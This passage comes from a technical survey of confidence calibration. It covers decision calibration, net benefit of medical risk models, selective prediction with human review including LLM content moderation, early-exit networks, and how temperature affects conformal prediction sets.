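A low CDL doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Suppose events and non-events are equally common, and a predictor states 0.51 before every event and 0.49 before every non-event. A user who acts at a threshold of 0.50 makes every decision correctly. A user with a threshold of 0.60 never acts and misses every event, so the CDL is high. Rounding both probabilities to 0.50 would make the predictor perfectly calibrated, but it would also remove the information behind the correct decisions at 0.50. The CDL would still fall to zero, because it measures only the loss that recalibration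 could recover, and recalibration couldn't restore that information.

### Decisions that depend on several classes

When there are more than two classes, a decision can depend on probabilities other than the largest. For example, whether to treat a lesion whose top class is "benign" depends on how much of the remaining probability goes to melanoma. Calibrated confidence does not support this kind of decision. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that it supports only decisions in which the user either names a class or says "I don't know", with a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount for declining.

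Full calibration would support every decision, but the amount of data needed to verify it can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise called decision calibration. It applies to a chosen set of loss functions and to the decision rules that are optimal for them. For every loss function $\ell$ in the set and every such rule $\delta$ with the same actions, it requires that

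$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y},\,\delta(f(X)))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,\,\delta(f(X)))\bigr]$$

The left side is the average loss if outcomes $\hat{Y}$ followed the stated probabilities $f(X)$. The right side is the average loss with the real outcomes $Y$. Decision calibration gives users two guarantees. They can't lower their loss by switching to a rule designed for another loss in the set, and they can compute the left side to predict their average loss before the outcomes are known. At a threshold of 0.5, only the second guarantee fails for the predictor that states 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.8 both fail, since a rule designed for a threshold of 0.95 would have avoided the losing bets.

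If every user chooses among at most $K$ actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with $K$ and the number of classes. The recalibration algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the decision rule that most clearly exposes the errors. Such a rule divides the predictions into one region per action, and the algorithm looks for the division with the largest average gaps between stated probabilities and observed class frequencies.
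2. Shift the probabilities in each region by that region's average gap.

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, using a network that was about 90% accurate. They applied temperature scaling first, then the algorithm, and evaluated the result on 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. The algorithm narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss but reduced the actual loss only slightly. They also designed a more realistic loss function for deciding whether to treat a patient. With this function, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration, and the two nearly matched afterwards. In these tests, miscalibration distorted the predicted loss more than it distorted the decisions. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, the benefit was smaller and the algorithm was more prone to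 overfitting.

### When a medical risk model is worse than no model

Medical researchers often judge a risk model by its net benefit. The model flags every patient whose stated risk is at or above a threshold $t$, and doctors treat the flagged patients. If $TP$ of the $n$ patients are flagged correctly and $FP$ are flagged wrongly,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

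The weight $t/(1-t)$ equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. At a threshold of 20%, the weight is one quarter. Van Calster and Vickers (2015) studied how miscalibration affects this measure in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*. They explain that a clinician with this threshold would accept no more than five biopsies to find one cancer.

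A useful model should do better than treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and better than treating everybody. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit to show when a model passes the first test. If the model flags a share $s$ of the patients and the event occurs in a share $r$ of those flagged,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{s}{1-t}\,(r-t)$$

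Treating only the patients the model flags is better than treating nobody exactly when the event rate among flagged patients exceeds the threshold, and better than treating everybody exactly when the event rate among the remaining patients is below the threshold.

Overestimated risks can make a model fail the first test. Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 20%, but only 45 of them, or 15%, have the disease. The net benefit is 0.045 − 0.255 × 0.25, or about −0.019. Using the model is therefore worse than treating nobody, by the equivalent of about 19 correct treatments per 1,000 patients.

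A model can pass both tests and still do harm through miscalibration. Suppose the 300 flagged patients include 100 with a true risk of 40% and 200 with a true risk of 12%. The event rate among all 300 is 21%, so the net benefit is slightly positive, at 0.005. A calibrated model would flag only the first 100 and reach a net benefit of 0.025. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration is harmful in such cases too, because a model should be compared with what it could achieve after recalibration.

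Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate and discrimination, then distorted the correct risks in four ways.

| Distortion | Can the model do worse than treating nobody? | Can it do worse than treating everybody? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too high | Yes, at thresholds above the event rate | No |
| Risks too low | No | Yes, at thresholds below the event rate |
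| Risks too extreme | Yes, at thresholds above the event rate | Yes, at thresholds below the event rate |
| Risks too moderate | No | No |

Risks that are too extreme resemble overconfidence, and risks that are too moderate resemble underconfidence. Both lowered the net benefit, but only the extreme ones ever made a model worse than having no model. The reason is clearest at a threshold well above the event rate. When a model with overly moderate risks flags a patient there, the true risk is even higher than the stated one, so treatment is justified. The model misses some patients who need treatment, but treating nobody would miss them too. A model with overly extreme risks flags patients whose true risk is below the threshold. The loss of net benefit was smaller when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

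The researchers found the same pattern in a real model. The model used five clinical measurements to predict whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, in which case surgery brings no benefit. They developed it on 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where its predicted risks were too extreme. At thresholds up to 0.15, it did worse than classifying every patient's tissue as benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than classifying none as benign. Recalibration removed both problems, but the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same Indiana patients, which makes it look better than it would on new ones.

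Van Calster and Vickers also cite a validation of a modified Framingham score, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Among general-practice patients in the United Kingdom, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease. The score overestimated the risk for both, and at thresholds of about 20% and above, using it was worse than treating nobody.

Models can overestimate risk much more severely when developers add extra copies of rare cases to the training data. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a 2026 model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. After this oversampling, its uncorrected risk estimates were on average more than 18 times too high. Adding the same constant to every logit made the average estimate match the observed rate. Temperature scaling would have been the wrong correction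 because the estimates needed to be lower rather than less spread out.

A calibrated model does no worse than either default on average and across the whole patient population, but Hoessly notes that it can do worse than a default within a subgroup. In a small sample, the event rate among flagged patients can also fall below the threshold by chance.

### Calibrating near the thresholds that matter

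If the threshold is known, calibration matters most near it. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes this point about treatment decisions. The point follows from the two-action rule, because a small error changes the decision only when the probability is close to the threshold. Standard recalibration fits all the held-out examples together, regardless of the threshold, so it may make the probabilities less accurate near the threshold while improving the fit elsewhere.

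Mishra and colleagues prove that a given risk score achieves its highest possible net benefit exactly when it is calibrated at the decision threshold, meaning that patients with a stated risk equal to the threshold have that risk. They assume that patients with higher scores have higher risk, and they consider only recalibrations that preserve the order of the scores. Every other patient's true risk is then on the same side of the threshold as their stated risk, so errors away from the threshold don't affect any decision.

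They propose two methods that use this result, both of which fit a slope and a shift to the logits, as Platt scaling does. The weighted method gives more weight to patients whose observed event rate is near the threshold. The constrained method picks the best-fitting slope and shift among those that bring the estimated net benefit within one standard error of the best achievable value.

In one simulation with a threshold of 30%, the original score underestimated risk near the threshold and overestimated it elsewhere. The table shows net benefit divided by the event rate, so the maximum is 1.

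| Patients used for recalibration | Original | Standard | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| 5,000 | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |

With 5,000 patients, the targeted methods improved the result about three times as much as standard recalibration did. With only 500, there were too few patients near the threshold for the weighted method to do better than standard recalibration.

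The same limitation appeared with real data. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. This threshold implies that the benefit to someone who would otherwise develop the disease is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not. Mishra and colleagues applied the guidelines' risk calculator to a large American cohort. Across all 4,830 eligible participants, standard recalibration came close to the best achievable net benefit. Among the 538 Black men, the calculator predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% developed the disease.

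In this group, the original score had a standardized net benefit of 0.175. After an adjustment for testing on the same patients, the estimates were 0.165 for standard recalibration, 0.211 for the constrained method and 0.295 for the weighted method. The weighted method's 95% confidence interval is 0.013 to 0.577, so we can't tell from these data whether its advantage is real.

Calibration can also be targeted when only a range of thresholds is known. In *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024), McKenna and Carse studied networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Missing a malignant lesion is worse than a false alarm, so every reasonable threshold for the probability of malignancy is below 0.5. They therefore fitted the temperature only on held-out images with a predicted probability of malignancy below 0.5. Changing the temperature never moves an image across 0.5, so this set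 stays the same during the fit. The table shows ECE on test images.

| Network and method | ECE below 0.5 | ECE at 0.5 and above |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, unscaled | 0.0264 | 0.0525 |
| EfficientNet, standard temperature | 0.0080 | 0.0135 |
| EfficientNet, targeted temperature | 0.0058 | 0.0287 |
| ResNet, unscaled | 0.0295 | 0.0383 |
| ResNet, standard temperature | 0.0161 | 0.0156 |
| ResNet, targeted temperature | 0.0151 | 0.0167 |

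Most of the improvement below 0.5 came from ordinary temperature scaling, and targeting added a little more. For EfficientNet, targeting doubled the error at 0.5 and above compared with ordinary scaling. This larger error doesn't change any decision as long as the thresholds stay below 0.5 and at least half of the lesions in the upper range are malignant. McKenna and Carse did not measure the cost of the resulting decisions, and they warn that targeting can make estimates of overall expected cost less accurate. They suggest reporting exact probabilities only in the well-calibrated range and describing the other lesions as more likely malignant than benign.

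## Confidence as a ranking: abstention, human review and early exit

A system that passes its most doubtful cases to a person may need only a ranking of cases by confidence. If reviewers can check 200 of every 1,000 cases, the system works well when most of its mistakes are among the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. Inflated probabilities don't prevent this as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

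### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a classifier answers an input only if a score, usually its confidence, is at least a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains or passes the case on. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks the inputs well, also lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

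The curve depends only on the order in which the classifier answers the inputs, so any transformation of the scores that keeps this order, such as halving every score, leaves the curve unchanged.

Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with a perfect ranking, which puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the risk of the perfect ranking at coverage $c$ is

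$$\text{risk}(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le a \\ 1 - a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of its inputs without a mistake. If it answered 90%, about 11% of its answers would be wrong. Real classifiers do worse, and Rabanser and Papernot bound the shortfall by a sum of several terms. One is ranking error, the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs first. The others come from noisy labels, the limits of the model, small samples, and practical problems such as a change in the data.

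The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A model that makes few mistakes can have a low AURC even if its confidence does little to distinguish them from correct predictions, so studies often report AUROC as well. The two measures can rank methods differently.

### An overconfident score that finds the errors

The 2026 essay from ICLR Blogposts compares several confidence scores for an image classifier that classifies half of its inputs correctly. Each score divides the images into two equal groups, but the groupings can differ between scores. The table adds the ECE and AUROC calculated from the essay's numbers.

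| Confidence in the two groups | Accuracy in the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 80% |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but using it to choose which half of the images to abstain on is no better than choosing at random. The score in the last row is badly overconfident, especially in the second group, where it gives 0.7 to answers that are right only 20% of the time. But with a threshold of 0.8, the classifier answers only the first group and reaches an accuracy of 80%, as it does with the calibrated score above it.

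Overconfidence makes it harder to find that threshold. Suppose a team wants 80% accuracy on the answered images and trusts the scores of 0.9 and 0.7. These average 0.80, so the team would answer every image and get only 50% right. It could catch the mistake by measuring the accuracy above each possible threshold on labelled examples. With the calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2, it could have chosen the right threshold without any new labels.

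A threshold based on penalties can go wrong in the same way. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $r$ for abstaining, answering is better when the probability of being right is at least $1 - r$ (Chow's rule). With $r = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.6. Both overconfident scores exceed it, so the classifier answers everything, for an average penalty of 0.50. Abstaining on everything would reduce the average to 0.40, and answering only the first group would reduce it to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. The scores contain all the information needed to choose the policy with the lowest penalty, but a user who treats them as true probabilities chooses the worst of the three.

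Recalibration also needs labels, but one set of labels can serve many later thresholds, including those of users who have no labels of their own. A team that has labels and needs only one threshold can choose it directly from an uncalibrated score. The estimate of accuracy above the threshold is only as good as the labelled sample. If 100 labelled examples lie above the threshold and the model gets 80 right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 1,600 examples and the same accuracy, it is about 2.

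### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

Training methods that improve calibration can still worsen the confidence ranking. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, using several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table shows their averages over three runs for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with AUROC out of 100. The last column shows the share of errors the network accepts when its confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of its correct predictions.

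| Training | AUROC | AURC | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76 | 0.99% | 45.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 1.07% | 45.9% |
| L1 penalty | 87.19 | 1.42% | 45.7% |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 1.51% | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 2.45% | 44.8% |

Mixup lowered the network's ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but also reduced its AUROC by almost four points. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of each training label over the other classes, reduced AUROC by almost nine points. Both methods made the network's confidence less useful for catching mistakes, although catching mistakes is one of the main reasons people give for wanting calibrated networks.

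The damage varied by method, dataset and threshold. Focal loss reduced ECE even more than Mixup did, to 1.60%, with no clear loss of AUROC. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered AUROC by only about two points, from 85.00 to 82.85, and Mixup by one. The last column of the table shows no clear harm from any method at a lenient threshold, where the network answers roughly 92% of inputs. Label smoothing lets through about as many errors there despite its much lower AUROC, so most of its damage must occur at stricter thresholds. It would therefore do more harm to a user who wants the network to answer only the surest cases than to one who refers only a few doubtful cases to a person.

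Like Wang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues think the methods erase information about which inputs are hard. With label smoothing, confidence in correct answers fell during training and overlapped more with confidence in wrong answers.

Temperature scaling does not retrain the network, but with three or more classes it can still change how inputs rank by confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on three networks and two data sets in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, a longer version of the study. With the temperature fitted on held-out images, AUROC fell by between 0.2 and 1.8 points, including a drop from 90.76 to 89.15 for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Even when they chose the temperature on the test images, the largest gain was 0.24 points, so no realistic choice of temperature would have helped much.

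Rabanser and Papernot point out that the 2023 comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers found the opposite, that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. The two findings are compatible because changing the temperature can move a wrong answer up or down the ranking. Neither finding is a reason to expect a large improvement from a single temperature.

### Improving both at once

Zhu and colleagues improved both calibration and ranking by training networks to reach flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They reasoned that if a correct answer survives such changes, its class must score well above the others. They expected wrong answers to change more easily, so flatter minima should widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

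They combined two existing techniques, the optimizer SAM (described earlier) and stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points along the training run. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the AUROC of the 110-layer network from 90.76 to 93.76 and cut its ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 85.00 to 87.24 and ECE fell from 15.71% to 3.41%. The ranking also improved on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where AUROC rose from 79.45 to 84.72.

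Better ranking does not always come with better calibration. Weight averaging alone raised a wide residual network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 1.5 points, but it also raised the network's ECE slightly, from 7.19% to 7.61%. Someone who compared only the ECEs would have rejected the network whose confidence better separated correct predictions from mistakes.

When training stops also affects ranking. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell in the last phase while test accuracy was still rising. Stopping earlier would have preserved the ranking but given a less accurate network. Searching for flat minima largely removed this late decline, so the researchers could train to the end with little loss in ranking quality.

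Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, replied to the first paper by Zhu's group more directly. They argue that calibration can help detect errors if it treats overconfident and underconfident classes differently. A network may be too sure of its answers for some classes and not sure enough for others, and a single temperature corrects only the general tendency. Their method first fits an ordinary temperature $T$, then gives each class $k$ its own:

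$$T_k = T\,(1 + \gamma\, m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the rescaled average of confidence minus accuracy for class $k$, which is negative if the class is underconfident, and $\gamma$ is a tuned parameter that sets the strength of the adjustment. When $\gamma$ is positive, overconfident classes get higher temperatures and underconfident classes get lower ones. The method can change the top answer because the logits of one input no longer share a temperature, although accuracy barely changed in the reported tests.

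They tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with a 50-layer network. As they referred more of the doubtful images to a hypothetical expert, only their method and ordinary temperature scaling gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than the uncalibrated network. Their method most clearly beat temperature scaling when the expert received between 15% and 40% of the images. The network trained with label smoothing was the most accurate before any referrals but fell behind once 5% of the images were referred. These results agree with those of Zhu's group on label smoothing but not on temperature scaling.

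The evidence that the new method helps is weaker than the evidence that label smoothing does harm. The comparison of methods covers one network on one data set, and Ao and colleagues rank images by the entropy of all the probabilities instead of by confidence. Still, the method could plausibly improve the ranking, because it adds information about which classes the network misjudges.

In their ImageNet results, the best choice of model depended on how many images the expert reviewed. Among the uncalibrated networks, SwinT had the highest accuracy when it answered everything. Once the expert took the most doubtful 15% of images, a Vision Transformer was more accurate on the rest. After class-wise calibration, SwinT kept its lead until the expert took 30%.

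Ao and colleagues also warn that, when the threshold is fixed, an underconfident network sends experts many cases that it has already answered correctly. Setting the threshold by the share of cases the experts can handle avoids this problem without calibration.

A score that ranks images well for one kind of filter can rank them poorly for another. Zhu and colleagues tested scores designed to detect images from classes the network had never seen. On CIFAR-100, one of these scores, computed from all the logits, detected ordinary mistakes with an AUROC of 76.80, compared with 84.91 for plain confidence. Ordinary mistakes tend to lie between two known classes, where confidence is low, whereas an unfamiliar image can lie far from every known class, where confidence may be high. A system that must catch both may need more than one score.

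### Sending doubtful content to human moderators

Content moderation is a clean test of the difference between calibration and ranking because each decision has only two outcomes. *Safety-Flag* turned seven public safety benchmarks into one task, where a language model either flags an item or lets it through. Each benchmark contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen option. The table covers six older open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its last three columns show the error rate when the model decides all the items, the 80% it is most confident about, or the 50% it is most confident about.

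| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before → after | All items | Surest 80% | Surest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 → 0.038 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 → 0.037 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 → 0.051 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 → 0.035 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 → 0.048 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
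| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 → 0.118 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Temperature scaling greatly reduced every model's ECE but didn't change the error rates in the last three columns, because with only two options it can't change how the items rank by confidence.

ECE is also a poor guide to which model benefits most from review. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B both start with an ECE of 0.125. If reviewers take the less certain half of the items, they receive about 84% of Qwen's errors but only 62% of OLMo's, compared with 50% for a random half. OLMo has a high error rate and a weak ranking despite its low ECE.

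The study found a similar split between two ways of measuring the same model's confidence. For all six models, the models' ratings of their own certainty from 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than the option probabilities, but the option probabilities ranked errors better. OLMo's ratings had an ECE of 0.040, against 0.127 for its option probabilities, but a worse AURC, at 0.305 against 0.246 (lower is better).

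Miscalibration can damage the ranking if it differs between kinds of content. The most confident half of OLMo's answers had an error rate of 24.7% when selected from all the benchmarks pooled together, but an average error rate of 19.3% when selected from each benchmark separately. This suggests that the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different benchmarks, so pooling ranked some unreliable answers above reliable ones. A single temperature for the whole model can't correct this, but a separate correction for each kind of content might. The effect was not general, since ranking each benchmark separately gave slightly worse results for Qwen2.5-7B.

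When reviewers receive every item below a fixed confidence threshold, rather than a fixed share of items, temperature scaling can greatly change their workload. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, a confidence of 0.999 becomes 0.68, so a team that reviews everything below 0.90 would have to review items it previously left to the model.

Sending low-confidence predictions to human reviewers also does little about a model's bias towards one kind of error. Llama flagged about 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. A team that considers misses much worse than false alarms would want reviewers to see more of the items that the model let through, even some it was fairly confident about. The test sets were balanced, but harmful items are usually much rarer on a real platform, so the error rates and perhaps the best choice of model would differ there.

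### Stopping a network early

Confidence can also determine how much computation an input receives. An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. After each one, the network stops if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise continues to the next. Easy inputs therefore exit early, while hard ones use more of the network. Higher thresholds usually give better accuracy but require more computation.

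Many researchers had assumed that better-calibrated exits would give a better trade-off between accuracy and computation. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Kubaty and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with MSDNet, an image network designed for early exits. They fitted a separate temperature for each exit on held-out images, then multiplied all the temperatures by 0.3 to make the network overconfident without changing its weights.

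They also set new thresholds for each version, using validation images. With exits numbered from 0 to $J-1$, the share of inputs that should leave at exit $j$ is

$$\text{share}(j) = \frac{q^{\,j}}{\sum_{l=0}^{J-1} q^{\,l}}$$

For example, with three exits and $q = 0.5$, 57% of inputs leave at the first exit, 29% at the second and 14% at the third. A smaller $q$ makes more inputs leave early and reduces computation. Because the thresholds adapt to the scores, an overconfident network does not stop earlier on average than a calibrated one.

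With the same amount of computation, the overconfident version was slightly more accurate than the calibrated one, probably because the images were ranked in a different order rather than because confidence was higher. As in the earlier four-class example, a lower temperature makes the ranking depend more on the top class's lead over the runner-up, and that lead seems to have been a slightly better guide to when to stop. The small losses that Zhu's group measured after temperature scaling are consistent with this, since correcting an overconfident network normally means raising the temperature.

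A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers distorted the confidence $c$ with a function that never changes the order of the images:

$$f_\alpha(c) = \frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(\frac{c - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 3$, a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.51 and 0.60 becomes 0.22. Calibration got much worse, but accuracy for a given amount of computation did not change. Apart from rounding and chance differences between validation and test images, it could not have changed, because each exit still releases the same share of the images in the same order. If the thresholds had stayed fixed, the distorted scores would have kept more images in the network and increased the computation.

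The gain from overconfidence is therefore real but narrow. All these experiments used MSDNet, and the main ones averaged three training runs. The researchers repeated the temperature test with small, medium and large versions and with other calibration methods, and the overconfident network again did slightly better. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one calibration method, but they provide little evidence about other architectures, where a lower temperature could make the confidence ranking worse.

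The 2026 version of the paper explains why calibrated exits are not enough. Suppose a network has two exits, the first right on 70% of images and the second on 90%, and the compute budget allows half of the images to continue to the second. If the first exit gives every image a confidence of 0.70, it is calibrated, but the network can only choose at random which images continue, and its accuracy is 80%. Now suppose the first exit gives a confidence of 0.95 to an easy half of the images and is right on 95% of them, and gives 0.45 to the hard half and is right on 45%. It is still calibrated and right on 70% of all images. If the second exit is right on 82% of the hard half, sending that half onward raises the network's accuracy to 88.5% with the same amount of computation.

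Even a good ranking of mistakes can waste computing. Some images are so difficult that no exit classifies them correctly. A calibrated network gives them low confidence, so it runs them through every layer and still misclassifies them. These images should go to a human reviewer first, but an early-exit network saves computing by stopping at once. Kubaty and colleagues therefore adjust the scores to reflect whether the current answer is right and whether a later exit is likely to do better. Across several benchmarks, networks with these adjusted scores balanced accuracy and computing better than networks with calibrated confidence.

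## Confidence fed into another procedure: prediction sets and ensembles

A network's probabilities are sometimes only an intermediate result. A prediction-set method turns them into a list of plausible classes, and an ensemble averages them with the probabilities of other networks. In both cases, calibrating the probabilities first can make the final output worse.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

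Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. It needs held-out labelled examples and a score that is higher the worse a class fits an input. The simplest score is 1 minus the network's probability for the class. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each of the $n$ held-out examples.
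3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$.
4. For a new input, score every class and return all those with a score of at most $q$.

With 99 held-out examples and $\alpha = 0.10$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.67 for fox, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for dog gets the set {fox, wolf}.

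The coverage follows from a ranking argument. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its true class is equally likely to have the lowest score of the 100, the second lowest, and so on. It is among the 90 lowest with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the set includes the true class. In general, if no scores are tied,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true class in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

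The argument holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Changing the temperature changes the held-out and new scores by the same rule, so coverage holds at any temperature, as long as the team picks the temperature without using the examples that set the threshold.

The coverage guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets. A network that scores classes at random still reaches 90% coverage by returning about 90% of all classes. Coverage is guaranteed only on average, so it could be 98% for one class and 70% for another.

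### Lower confidence enlarges adaptive sets

Adaptive Prediction Sets, or APS, is a conformal method that aims for more even coverage between easy and hard inputs. Its score for a class is the probability of that class plus the probabilities of all classes ranked above it:

$$s(x, y) = p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(r)}$$

Here $r$ is the rank of class $y$. To build a set, the method adds classes from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches the threshold. The usual version randomly decides whether to include the last class, to avoid exceeding the target coverage. A variant called RAPS adds a penalty for low-ranked classes to keep the sets smaller.

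Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested six calibration methods with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* All six lowered ECE but enlarged the APS sets at 90% coverage. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 8.79% to 3.62% but raised the average set size from 4.91 classes to 6.69. Label smoothing and Mixup raised it to about 12. Many researchers had applied temperature scaling before APS, assuming that better probabilities would give better sets.

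Another experiment varied the temperature $T$ directly, using VGG16, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet. Lowering $T$ from 1.3 to 0.5 shrank the average prediction set from about 20 classes to 5.

This is not obvious from the formula, because raising the temperature lowers both the running totals and the threshold. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, argue that the threshold falls by less than the running totals, because it comes from a hard held-out example whose probabilities are already spread out.

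Suppose there are ten classes, and the example that sets the threshold has probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 for its top three classes, and the third is the true class. The other seven share the remaining 0.10. A typical new image has a probability of 0.91 for its top class and 0.01 for each of the others.

| Temperature | Threshold | Top class of the new image | Each other class | Classes in its set |
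|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.054 | 4 |

The higher temperature moves a lot of the new image's probability to its nine unlikely classes, so the set has to include three of them to reach the threshold. The theory behind this account is incomplete. Dabah and Tirer's proof covers only small changes around a hard example. Xi and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the average set size falls as $T$ falls, which doesn't show that the size itself must fall.

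Extremely low temperatures enlarge the sets again. Xi and colleagues found that an 18-layer network's APS sets grew as $T$ fell from 0.20 to 0.12. At such temperatures the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero, so the running total stops rising and many unlikely classes get the same score. If the threshold reaches that score, the set includes all of them.

### Smaller sets or more even coverage

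Dabah and Tirer measured both set size and coverage for individual classes. The table shows some of their results before and after temperature scaling, with a target of 90% coverage. "Simple sets" use 1 minus the class probability as the score. The coverage gap is the average distance from 90%, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes furthest from it.

| Data set and network | Fitted $T$ | Size of simple sets | Size of APS sets | Coverage gap with APS |
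|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50-layer | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50-layer | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |

Scaling made the APS sets larger but evened out coverage between classes. The simple sets hardly changed in size, and their coverage gaps, which were larger than those of APS, showed no clear trend. On CIFAR-10, the network is right about 95% of the time, so the top class alone is usually enough and temperature has little effect. (An average size below 1 means that some sets are empty.)

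Whether the overconfident network is better for APS therefore depends on what the user needs. Short sets save time for a doctor who has to consider every diagnosis in them. But they are dangerous if they are short because they leave out one disease too often, and average coverage would not reveal this.

Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures, one fitted in the usual way for the probabilities that people see and another for building the prediction sets. The data used to fit the first temperature can also be used to estimate set size and coverage gaps at other temperatures. The examples used to set the conformal threshold must be kept separate from that data.

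Xi and colleagues choose the second temperature automatically, by minimizing the squared difference between the threshold and the true class's APS score. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, this gave a temperature of 0.705 and reduced the average set from 9.06 classes to 4.79, with coverage still at 90%. They warn that the method may not make coverage more even, and Dabah and Tirer's results suggest that a lower temperature would make it less even.

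Later studies found the same effect of temperature on set size. *LATA* (2026) tested models that link medical images to text. APS and RAPS sets grew as the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.4, while simple sets varied little and were smallest in the middle of the range. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) compared five temperatures from 0.05 to 1 and used the calibration set to choose 0.1, which gave the smallest sets, with coverage of 89.7% against a target of 90%. If the study also used those examples to set the threshold, the coverage guarantee no longer strictly applies.

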